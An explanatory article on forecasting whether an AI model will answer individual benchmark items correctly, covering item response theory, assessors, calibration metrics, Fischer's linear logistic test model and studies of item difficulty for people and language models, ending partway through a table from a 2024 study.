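# Predicting whether an AI model will answer a given question correctly from what the question demands

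## From an average score to a probability for each question

AI developers usually report a model's ability as an average. They run the model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with known answers, and publish the share it got right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this average is little help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem. Someone who knew only the average would forecast a 79.8% chance of success on both a very easy AIME problem and a very hard one, which is presumably too low for the easy problem and too high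 for the hard one.

The alternative is to estimate a separate probability of success for each question, based on how much reasoning it requires, what knowledge it requires and how long the work is. Many of the ideas come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities with tests, and are decades older than language models. The AIME example comes from ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a recent attempt to apply these ideas to AI. ADeLe consists of a set of scoring rubrics and 16,108 questions scored on each rubric.

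An *item* is one question or task in a test or benchmark, and a *subject* is the person or AI system that takes the test. A *demand* is how much of one ability or kind of knowledge an item requires, scored on a scale. One example, from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), the version of the ADeLe paper that *Nature* published under the same title, is the number of digits in an arithmetic problem. Most items make several demands, and the list of their scores is the item's *demand profile*. *Difficulty* is a single number for how hard the item is overall. *Ability* is the level of demand or difficulty at which a subject succeeds half the time, so a subject with an ability of 4 on some scale still fails about half of the items at level 4.

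### The case against a single average

A model's average score depends as much on the questions as on the model. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones. It scores 83% on a benchmark with four easy questions for every hard one. On a benchmark with four hard questions for every easy one, the same model scores 47%. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that a score of 70% on one set of logical-reasoning benchmarks need not reflect more capability than 50% on another.

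This mattered less when each model did one job. A spam filter that catches 98% of the spam in a test will probably catch about the same share in use if the test mail resembles the real mail. The ADeLe Team wrote in a 2026 explainer that an aggregate score is informative if test conditions match the conditions of use, and that for general-purpose models they no longer do.

Averages also hide differences between models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The models scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven correct answers on 5,761 items. Yet OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deductions involving three objects. This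 difference would matter to anyone choosing a model for deductions.

Such differences do not always come from ability. Luo and colleagues also compared two variants of the smaller model Mistral 7B, which got 109 and 113 of 250 items right on a task about humorous edits to names. One variant was ahead by about 30 percentage points on items whose correct option was A, and the other by about 35 points on items whose correct option was C. A forecast for individual items has to account for such quirks as well as real differences in skill.

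*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues, 2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, and another as the fog thickens. The performance of two more depends on both conditions together, and the last two fail in a pattern that no simple formula captures. A passenger can plan around the first system's failures by looking at a map, but can't plan around those of the last two. The paper uses the name "predictable AI" for the field that aims to anticipate where a system will perform correctly and safely, before anyone relies on it there. The field's proponents would prioritize this over higher average performance.

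### Ability against difficulty: three models from psychometrics

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from a subject's ability and an item's properties. The simplest is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960:

P = σ(θ − b)

Here P is the probability that the subject answers the item correctly, θ (theta) is the subject's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. It turns any number into a probability, which is 0.5 when x is zero, close to 1 when x is large and close to 0 when x is far below zero. Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and the probability depends only on the difference between them.

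If an item has b = 1.5 and a subject has θ = 0.5, the gap θ − b is −1, and the subject's chance of answering correctly is σ(−1) = 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 0.27. A stronger subject with θ = 2.5 has a gap of +1 and a chance of about 0.73.

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates weak from strong subjects equally sharply. Real items vary in this, so the two-parameter model adds a number a, the item's discrimination, which must be above zero:

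P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 2, the weaker subject's chance of answering the same item correctly falls to σ(−2) = 0.12, and the stronger subject's rises to σ(2) = 0.88. If a were close to zero, both would have nearly the same chance, so a right answer would be weak evidence of ability.

Both formulas let the chance of success sink towards zero for a weak enough subject. On a multiple-choice test that is wrong, because even blind guessing succeeds sometimes. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c:

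P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

With four equally tempting options, c is 0.25. The weaker subject now has a chance of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.34, and the stronger one 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.91. The table also includes a subject whose ability equals the item's difficulty.

| Subject's ability (item difficulty b = 1.5) | Rasch | Two-parameter (a = 2) | Three-parameter (a = 2, c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
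| θ = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| θ = 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Guessing raises the weakest subject's chance of answering correctly by 22 percentage points and the strongest subject's by three. It also raises the middle subject's chance above 50%, so difficulty can be defined as the ability that gives a 50% chance of success only if guessing is ignored.

How much the third parameter, c, matters depends on the format of the test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted all three models to the answers of just over 100 language models and used each fit to select the more informative half of the items. Adding c hardly changed the selection on open-ended mathematics problems, where the median overlap between the two-parameter and three-parameter selections was 0.92 (1 means identical sets). The median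 overlap on multiple-choice questions was 0.59.

These models have two weaknesses for forecasting. First, a statistician finds the values of b, a and c that best fit a table of right and wrong answers from many subjects, so an item that nobody has attempted has no b. Second, all the parameters may shift when the population of subjects changes, as it does with every new generation of AI models. Zhou and colleagues point out both weaknesses in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973 avoids the first by computing difficulty from features of the item.

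The other weakness is that each subject has only one θ. In the Rasch model, the ability estimates of subjects who took the same test depend only on how many items each got right. OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose scores differ by seven correct answers, would get almost the same θ and therefore almost the same forecast on every item, whether it tests adjectives or deduction. Distinguishing them requires more than one ability per subject. Zhou and colleagues give a toy example with four scales, in which a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system exceeds the demands on three scales, but the forecast is failure because the item requires 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2.

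### Assessors

An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts whether a subject will succeed on an item, without running the subject on it. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the idea. Despite the paper's title, the subject does not train on the test questions. The assessor trains on the subject's test results.

Researchers run the model on a few thousand questions and mark each answer right or wrong. They describe each question by features, which may be its raw text, a numerical summary of its words or its demand scores, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the mark from those features. Given the features of a new question, the classifier, or assessor, returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write this as R̂(r | π, μ), the estimated probability of a result r given a system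 π and a problem μ, and they propose that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor.

An assessor makes its forecast before the subject has produced anything, unlike a filter or verifier, which inspects a finished answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concedes that judging the output is easier, especially for safety, but this means paying for the run first, and in some settings the run itself is the risk. Users also can't simply trust their own sense of what a model can do. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Nicholas Carlini in which people's predictions of whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly were only marginally better than chance, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and people may have become better at predicting since.

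### How to judge the forecasts

We cannot judge a 70% forecast from one item, since both success and failure are compatible with it. With many items, we can check whether forecasts were higher for the items the subject got right than for those it got wrong. We can also check calibration, which means that the subject succeeds on about 70% of the items with forecasts near 70%, and likewise at other levels.

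Here are ten invented items, with an assessor's forecasts and what the subject then did.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The usual measure of the first property is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. The six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. A, B and C each rank above all four failures, which gives 12 pairs. E and F each rank above three failures (G, I and J), which gives six more, and H ranks above two (I and J). The success therefore has the higher forecast in 20 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83. A perfect ranking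 would give 1, and shuffling the forecasts at random would give 0.5 on average.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups items with similar forecasts, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

- Items A to D have an average forecast of 0.875 and a success rate of 0.75, a gap of 0.125.
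- Items E to G have an average forecast of 0.60 and a success rate of 0.67, a gap of 0.067.
- Items H to J have an average forecast of 0.20 and a success rate of 0.33, a gap of 0.133.

Weighted by group size, the ECE is (4 × 0.125 + 3 × 0.067 + 3 × 0.133)/10, or 0.11.

If the benchmark average replaces the assessor, the forecast is 0.60 for every item, because the subject got six of the ten right. All ten items fall into one group, where the average forecast and the success rate are both 0.60, so the ECE is zero, which is better than the assessor's. But all 24 pairs are now ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. The forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one item from another, and the 79.8% for AIME has the same problem.

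An assessor can also rank items well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Halving all ten of the assessor's forecasts preserves their order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the ECE, calculated with the same three groups, rises from 0.11 to about 0.31. The halved forecasts would still be useful for deciding which items to send to a human reviewer first, but not for estimating how many errors to expect.

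ECE depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Zhou and colleagues use ten groups of equal width (forecasts from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), which is reasonable with 16,108 items. With only ten items, the same grouping would leave most groups with one or two members, and chance alone would inflate the error.

The Brier score doesn't use groups. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. It reflects both ranking and calibration. In the example, the assessor scores 0.18 and the constant forecast scores 0.24. Even the best possible assessor often can't reach zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an event that happens at random 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 0.7 every time, and its Brier score is still 0.21. Many language models can answer the same question differently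 on different runs, so some of an assessor's error may come from randomness in the model's answers.

### Familiar items, new tasks and new benchmarks

All of these scores depend heavily on which items the assessor was trained on. In the most lenient test, the researcher shuffles the items, trains the assessor on most of them and scores it on the rest. Each test item then closely resembles some training items, with the same source and layout and often similar wording. An assessor can do well by learning to recognise an item's source and how well the subject usually does on items from that source, without learning what makes an item hard.

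A new-task test removes part of that help by leaving whole tasks out of the training data and scoring the assessor on them. ADeLe's questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. One benchmark, MMLU-Pro, is a multiple-choice exam whose subjects count as separate tasks. If the law questions are left out of the training data, the assessor has to predict whether the model will answer them correctly using what it learned from the other tasks, but those still include history and philosophy questions in the same exam format.

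When MMLU-Pro is the new benchmark in a test, the assessor's training data contain none of its questions and no examples of its format. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a framework for comparing assessors, combines the two ends of this range. It trains each assessor on one part of MMLU-Pro, then scores it on the remaining part and on BBH, which is not in the training data.

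Of these tests, the new-benchmark test is the closest to deployment. A company that wants a model to handle insurance claims starts with no graded results on such claims, only results on public benchmarks, whose items differ from the claims in wording, difficulty and mix of demands. Zhou and colleagues note that even within one domain, real problems may be harder or easier than the benchmark's. The constant forecast is also no longer calibrated when the average score changes. If the subject averages 60% on the old items and 30% on the new ones, a forecast of 0.60 is off by 30 points, and its AUROC is still 0.5. Assessors, including ADeLe's, also predict less well on new benchmarks, though some get much worse than others.

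Predictions are probably less accurate in real use than even on a new benchmark. Zhou and colleagues included only items with an objective answer that a grader could check automatically. They excluded tasks that call for long passages or allow several valid answers, which make up much of what people ask of language models. Anyone setting a threshold for when to rely on a model would do better to start from the new-benchmark figures than from the familiar-item ones, and to treat even the new-benchmark figures as somewhat optimistic.

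## Fischer's linear logistic test model

In 1973 Gerhard Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, proposed calculating an item's difficulty b from the operations needed to solve it, instead of from people's answers to it. A researcher who knows how much difficulty each operation adds can calculate a new item's difficulty before anyone attempts it.

Fischer was mainly interested in teaching. Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, trace the model to a wish to break school subjects into small units that pupils could master one at a time, and to find out how hard each unit was. The linear logistic test model (LLTM) keeps the Rasch formula, P = σ(θ − b), but replaces the free-standing b with a sum:

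b = Σ qₖηₖ + constant

Here qₖ is the number of times the item requires operation k, and ηₖ (eta) is the difficulty that each use adds. The constant is the difficulty of an item that requires none of the listed operations.

### From operations to a forecast

In an invented test of mental arithmetic, difficulty depends on two operations. Carrying a digit to the next column adds 0.8 each time, and a second arithmetic step, here a subtraction after the addition, adds 0.5. The constant is −1.0.

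| Item | Carries | Second operation | Difficulty b | Chance of success at θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 14 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.92 |
| 27 + 15 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.85 |
| 23 + 14 − 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| 68 + 57 − 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.60 |
| 468 + 757 − 4 (new) | 3 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.40 |

The fourth item has two carries and a second operation, so its difficulty is −1.0 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.1. A person of ability 1.5 solves it with probability σ(0.4), or 0.60. Nobody has attempted the last item, but we can still calculate its difficulty. It has one more carry than the fourth, which raises the difficulty to 1.9 and lowers the same person's probability of solving it to σ(−0.4), or 0.40.

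The two columns of counts are the *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each item and a column for each operation. Subject experts fill it in before the analysis. ADeLe's table of demand scores is a Q-matrix with graded entries.

The η values come from people's answers to the items they attempted. Among people who got exactly one of the first two items right, the odds that it was the first are e^(b₂ − b₁) under the Rasch model, because the person's ability cancels out. If 69 out of 100 such people solved 23 + 14 and 31 solved 27 + 15, the difference in difficulty is ln(69/31) = 0.8, so one carry adds 0.8 to an item's difficulty. Software fits all the items together by finding the η values that make the observed answers most probable, given each person's total score.

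The design of the test limits what the software can estimate. If every item had one carry, the software could not separate how much a carry adds to an item's difficulty from the constant. The test must also have fewer operations than items, and some items must combine operations to connect the separate parts of the test.

Forecasting also requires the η values to hold for the people who will take the new items. Baghaei and Kubinger cite three encouraging studies of the Viennese Matrices Test, a nonverbal intelligence test, in which the values stayed more or less stable across populations, though all the populations were human.

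### Fischer's calculus problems

Fischer's data came from a test of 29 differential calculus problems. He listed eight rules that the problems required: differentiating a polynomial, the product rule, the quotient rule, compound functions, and the derivatives of sine, cosine, the exponential and the logarithm. All except the product rule and the exponential made a statistically significant contribution to difficulty. The difficulties he calculated from the rules correlated at 0.87 with those the Rasch model estimated separately for each problem.

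Fischer first filled the Q-matrix with counts of how often each problem used each rule, but some of the η values came out negative, as if needing a rule made a problem easier. These were rules that many problems used more than once. He concluded that a student who has mastered a rule can apply it again without added difficulty, so he replaced the counts with 1 for "needed" and 0 for "not needed". All the values then became positive. In the arithmetic example, the same change would lower the difficulty of 68 + 57 − 4 from 1.1 to 0.3, because the second carry would add nothing. However, Kubinger later obtained positive values and a good fit with counts, so neither coding is right for every test.

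The list of operations sometimes omits features that affect an item's difficulty but have little to do with the subject. Kubinger analysed a university statistics exam by operations such as checking whether data are normally distributed, and the model fitted poorly. It fitted as well as the Rasch model once he added each item's position in the booklet and the length of its text. Sonnleitner had to add the number of answer options and the number of correct ones to account for the item difficulties in a German reading test.

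### Why the model fails the strict test

The usual way to check the LLTM's fit is to compare it with the Rasch model on the same answers. The Rasch model gives each item its own difficulty, so it always fits at least as well. Statisticians use a likelihood-ratio test to judge whether its advantage is larger than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the probability each assigns to the data), and they compare it with a threshold that depends on how many fewer parameters the LLTM has.

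Baghaei and Kubinger ran this test on 1,550 applicants' answers to 12 English reading questions from a PhD entrance exam in Iran, with four operations in the Q-matrix. The statistic was 1,108, far above the threshold of 14, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at only 0.58. By both measures, the four operations predicted the questions' difficulty poorly.

Usually the two measures disagree. Wilson and De Boeck's 2004 book chapter, *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, used a questionnaire about verbal aggression. Its 24 items ask whether a person would curse, scold or shout, or would want to, in various frustrating situations, and "difficulty" means how reluctant people are to say yes. The LLTM replaced the 24 difficulties with five numbers based on the behaviour, who was to blame, and whether the item asked about doing it or only wanting to. It clearly failed the strict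 test, with a statistic of 159.6 on 19 degrees of freedom (the threshold is about 30), yet its difficulties correlated at 0.94 with the Rasch ones. For wanting to scold when a bus fails to stop, the LLTM difficulty is −0.70 and the Rasch difficulty is −0.57.

A gap of 0.13 hardly matters for a forecast, but the LLTM has no error term, so it implies that every difficulty equals its sum exactly. With enough respondents, the fit test will detect even small departures from the model. In *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017) simulated answers that followed the LLTM perfectly. The fit test rejected the model in 4.7% of the data sets for one exam and 4.5% for another, close to the expected 5%. The frequent rejections in practice therefore point to real, though often small, errors in the Q-matrices.

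The correlation has the opposite fault, because it can be fairly high even when the Q-matrix is meaningless. Baghaei and Hohensinn also analysed real answers to a listening test and a reading test using thousands of Q-matrices filled with random zeros and ones, and the correlations still averaged 0.50 to 0.55. They propose 0.78 as the minimum for a Q-matrix to count as meaningful. The experts' matrix for the listening test reached 0.85, but the one for the reading test reached only 0.72.

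Chance correlations are this high because a few adjustable numbers can fit a short list of difficulties fairly well, even if the numbers stand for nothing relevant. In an ordinary regression on irrelevant features, the expected squared correlation is the number of features divided by one less than the number of items. By this rough guide, chance would give a correlation of about 0.53 for Fischer's eight rules and 29 problems, well below his 0.87. For the Iranian exam, with four operations and 12 questions, chance would give about 0.60, so the observed 0.58 is no evidence for the Q-matrix.

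Even the high correlations are weaker evidence about forecasting than they seem, because each analysis tested the formula on the same items used to estimate the η values. A fair test of forecasts for new items would leave some items out of the estimation.

### An error term for each item

The repair is to admit that the listed operations don't explain everything:

b = Σ qₖηₖ + constant + ε

The new term ε (epsilon) is the part of an item's difficulty that its operations don't explain. The model treats ε as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread estimated from the data. This spread shows how large the unexplained part is, whereas the strict test could only check whether it was exactly zero. *Random Item IRT Models* (De Boeck, 2008) made the general case for treating item difficulties as random, and *The estimation of item response models with the lmer function*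 (2011) gives code for fitting the LLTM with ε in a standard statistics package.

The error term also shows how far to trust a forecast. Suppose ε has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the arithmetic test. The new item's predicted difficulty is still 1.9, but the true difficulty of 95% of such items will lie between about 0.9 and 2.9. Over that range, the chance of success for a person of ability 1.5 falls from about 0.65 to 0.20. Averaged over many such items, it is about 0.41, almost the same as without the error, so forecasts can be well calibrated overall but far off for a particular item. If an item is harder than the formula predicts, the forecasts will be too optimistic for everyone who attempts it, and testing more people on other items won't correct this.

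### Matrix puzzles built to a formula

The LLTM tends to do better when the test's designers start from a theory of what makes the items hard. Susan Embretson did this with matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker works out the rules behind a grid of figures and fills in the missing one. Earlier research by Carpenter, Just and Shell had suggested that difficulty depends mainly on how many rules there are and how abstract they are, for instance whether the figures correspond directly from cell to cell.

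In published tests such features tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the difficulty. Embretson, in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, describes puzzles that vary them separately. She analysed 90 of these, built from 30 structures with three versions each. The versions of a structure shared the same rules but used different shapes. Her formula for a new puzzle's difficulty is

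b = −2.142 + 0.715 × (number of rules) + 0.784 × (abstraction) − 0.748 × (fusion) − 0.373 × (distortion)

The last two features, which describe how the figures are drawn, are whether separate shapes merge into one and whether a shape appears distorted. A puzzle with three rules and none of the other features has a difficulty of 0.00. With a fourth rule and an abstraction score of 1, the difficulty rises to 1.50. A second formula predicts each puzzle's discrimination, the number a in the two-parameter model. Together, the two formulas give a person of ability 1 a 78% chance of solving the first puzzle and a 35% chance of solving the second.

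Embretson compared several models on an index that gives 0 to a model that treats all 90 puzzles as alike and 1 to a full model that gives each puzzle its own difficulty and discrimination. The LLTM reached 0.71 with seven parameters, while the full model has 180. Using the features to predict discrimination as well raised the index only to 0.74. A model with separate parameters for each of the 30 structures reached 0.94, so the features missed much of what made some structures harder than others, while changing the shapes within a structure made little difference. A forecast for a new puzzle is therefore more reliable if the puzzle uses a known structure.

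Embretson wanted a computer to generate puzzles during a test and use them at once, without trying them out first. Several studies she cites found that replacing measured difficulties with predicted ones made estimates of people's ability only modestly less precise, and that a few extra items made up for the loss. This works because errors in the predicted difficulties of individual items partly cancel over a whole test. There is no such cancellation when predicting whether a person will solve one particular item.

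### Several abilities per person

The LLTM explains differences between items but not between people. Wilson and De Boeck present it as one of four models, which differ in whether they explain the items, the people, both or neither. The Rasch model explains neither. To explain people, the analyst replaces θ with a weighted sum of personal characteristics plus an error term. In the aggression data, a general measure of how easily people get angry accounted for only about 4% of the variation between them. This family of models is called *explanatory item response theory*, and it also includes versions with several abilities per person.

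One such version gives each person their own η values. For example, Ana and Ben might both have ability 1.5 in the arithmetic test, but a carry adds 0.4 to the difficulty for Ana and 1.2 for Ben, while a second operation adds 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. On a sum with three carries and no second operation, Ana's chance of answering correctly is σ(1.3) = 0.79 and Ben's is σ(−1.1) = 0.25. On 23 + 14 − 5, which has a second operation but no carries, Ana's chance is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.92. The original LLTM would give them the same chance as each other on every item.

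Most cognitive diagnosis models replace ability with a list of skills, each of which a person either has or lacks, and use a Q-matrix to record which skills each item requires. A common example is the DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"). It might give people who have all the required skills a 90% chance of success, allowing for slips, and everyone else a 20% chance, allowing for lucky guesses. A person who lacks one of three required skills then has the same chance of success as one who lacks all three.

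DINA assumes that skills can't compensate for one another. This is plausible for translating a Finnish poem, since skill at verse doesn't help someone who knows no Finnish. But on a multiple-choice history question, someone who has forgotten a date may be able to reason it out.

The choice between these assumptions can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose an item requires two skills, and a person exceeds the requirement by 3 on one and falls short by 2 on the other. A compensating model adds the gaps and gives σ(3 − 2) = 0.73. A non-compensating model can multiply the chances for the two skills, which gives σ(3) × σ(−2) = 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.11. For a person who exceeds both requirements by 0.5, the compensating forecast is again 0.73, but the product is 0.39. Zhou and colleagues' toy example with four scales used a non-compensating rule.

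Carpenter, Just and Shell's theory of matrix puzzles suggests that they should be non-compensatory, because a solver has to discover each rule and keep track of the rules already found, and failing at either spoils the answer. Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, tested this with data from 633 people, recruited mainly through schools and clubs for the intellectually gifted. They compared the LLTM, which adds up the difficulties of a puzzle's components, with a model that multiplies the chances of coping with each component. On 18 puzzles, difficulties from the additive model correlated at 0.91 with the measured ones, and those from the multiplicative model at 0.70. Among people who took the test online, whose answers were not used to fit either model, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.73. Because the two models'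 parameters are also estimated differently, Preuß and Preckel checked the result with ordinary regressions and found that interactions between components added nothing.

This is good evidence that the effects of a matrix puzzle's features add up, at least for this group, but weaker evidence that one skill can make up for another. Both models gave each person a single ability, so neither could represent someone who is good at finding rules and bad at keeping track of them. The participants had also worked through a booklet explaining all the rules before they began, so probably few of them lacked a required skill altogether. Settling the question would require testing people with much more uneven skills, using a model that measures those skills separately.

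## Difficulty for people as a guide to difficulty for models

Fischer and Embretson could calculate an item's difficulty because they knew which operations it required. Most exam questions lack such a theory, so exam boards usually try new ones on students first, which is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore long tried to predict difficulty from a question's text. These predictions could also forecast AI performance if models failed on the questions that people find hard. This was largely true of language models up to 2023, but it is much less true of the strongest recent ones.

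### From word counts to solution steps

The oldest features are simple counts, such as the length of a text and how common its words are. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, trace the approach to 1981, when Drum and colleagues used surface features of passages, questions and answer options to account for about three-quarters of the variation in difficulty on standardized reading tests. Later researchers added *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the meaning of a text.

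Counts capture little of the work needed to solve a problem. Suppose a shirt costs 8,000 pesos after a 20% discount, and a student must find the original price. The text is short and uses common words, but the solution takes two steps (recognising that 8,000 is 80% of the price, then dividing by 0.8). A student who adds 20% to 8,000 will get 9,600 instead of 10,000, and the question is harder still if 9,600 is one of the answer options. Judging the number of steps, the likely misconceptions and the cognitive level (such as recalling a fact or applying a procedure) used to require a human expert, but researchers now often use a language model.

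Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, compared such judgments with those of human experts. Eight models labelled how much of a passage a reader needs to check a statement, and how far the statement departs from the passage's wording. In a story about a baking contest, "Mia's specialty was a chocolate cake" nearly repeats a sentence, while readers have to infer "Mia's cake was better than the other contestants' cakes" from her victory. The best scores were 74.8 for the first feature and 82.0 for the second, where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts. Models sometimes judged a statement correctly but named the wrong sentences as evidence, so a model that can solve an item may still describe it incorrectly.

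Hoyl (2026), in *Synthetic Student Responses*, measured how much these features add. The data were about 252,000 answers that 1,875 students gave to 4,696 questions on a Chilean platform for learning mathematics. Hoyl set aside 470 questions and used the rest to develop a neural network that predicts whether a given student will answer a given question correctly. The network then predicted each student's answers to the 470 questions, and Hoyl fitted the Rasch model to these synthetic answers as if they were real.

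The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.78 with those calculated from students' real answers. The correlation was 0.68 when embeddings were the only description of a question, and adding word counts, symbol counts and the similarity of the answer options did not raise it. The whole improvement came from features that Google's Gemini models extracted, including the number of solution steps, the number of likely misconceptions, the plausibility of the wrong options and the level in Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level classification of cognitive tasks.

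A correlation of 0.78 is useful for assembling an exam, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about the difficulty of any single question. The typical error was 1.19 on the Rasch scale, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 77% or 23%. Hoyl calculates that about 5,800 real answers, or only about 12 per question, would have given equally accurate difficulty estimates. The network's forecasts of individual answers had an AUROC of 0.78 and were right 75% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that students got about 72% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate.

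More information about the text can also make forecasts worse. In *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, Sharpnack and Lo (2026) studied practice items for the Duolingo English Test in which the test-taker completes a word in a passage, such as "inter___". They used 468 items to fit a formula that predicts an item's difficulty and discrimination from 15 features, much as Embretson did for matrix puzzles, and tested it on 117 others. The features included the word's length, its frequency in American English and how well the visible letters narrow down the possible words.

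Sharpnack and Lo scored the forecasts by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what the test-taker did. Lower is better. Forecasts from the 15 features alone scored 0.431. Adding embeddings from BERT, an early language model, raised the loss to 0.478, and embeddings alone gave 0.539. A failed training run that gave every item the same difficulty and discrimination scored 0.482, so adding the embeddings cancelled nearly all the benefit of the 15 features. According to Sharpnack and Lo, the formula picked up accidental patterns because it had only 468 items to learn from and so many numbers describing each one. Hoyl had seven times as many training questions, which may be why embeddings helped there.

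### Asking a language model how hard a question is

A simpler method is to show a language model the question and ask how hard it is. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) tried this in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, using 1,031 multiple-choice questions with official IRT difficulties from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Ten models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, rated the questions from 1 to 10, and most of the models were given eight different prompts.

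With each model's best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings had the highest rank correlation with the official difficulties, at 0.37. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the questions.) Giving every question the average difficulty would produce a typical error of 1.19 points, and no model did better. Llama 3.2 came closest at 1.40, mainly because its ratings stayed near the average. Its rank correlation was only 0.10.

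All ten models rated the questions too easy on average, o3 by about three points, which corresponds to a difference of 2 in the difficulty parameter b. For an item with a discrimination of 1, and ignoring guessing, o3's rating would predict an 88% chance of success for a student whose actual chance is 50%. Adding a constant to a model's ratings corrects their average but leaves their order unchanged. Errors were also larger on questions with diagrams, which the models received only as written descriptions.

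Wang and colleagues found that newer models underestimated difficulty more than older ones. They asked nine GPT models to label 217 reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They scored the labels by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises confusing easy with hard more than confusing neighbouring levels. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the nine, at 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on about a thousand questions with known levels, reached 0.625, although GPT-4.1 got slightly more labels exactly right.

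GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5% of them as hard. Both labelled 57% of them as easy. More reasoning made GPT-5 worse, with kappa falling from 0.41 at the minimal setting to 0.20 at the default. Its rank correlation fell much less, from 0.52 to 0.46, so it still ordered the questions moderately well even though it hardly ever used the label "hard". In a separate run on 1,338 questions, telling GPT-5 to play a weak student raised kappa from 0.14 to 0.43. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds nearly everything easy can't tell what students will struggle with.

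Language models therefore seem more useful for describing what a question requires than for judging its overall difficulty. The comparison is loose because Hoyl's network, unlike the ENEM models, also learned from students' answers. ADeLe also uses a language model to score specific demands.

### The 2024 *Nature* study

The best-known test of whether difficulty for people predicts model errors is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The 32 models tested, from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, are now old; the newest are versions of GPT-4 from 2023. The researchers chose five tasks and a measure of difficulty for each. They then converted all five measures to one scale from 0 to 100, using people's estimates of how likely a person would be to fail.

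| Task | Measure of difficulty | Example | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35% |
| Solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "ngiotuq" (quoting) | 50% |
| Naming the largest city near another | How little known the city is | Within 27 km of Toronto | 92% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | Human judgments of difficulty | What shining a light through a diamond can do | 37% |
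| Transforming information | Length of input and output, and edits needed | Extracting the domain from an email address | 39% |

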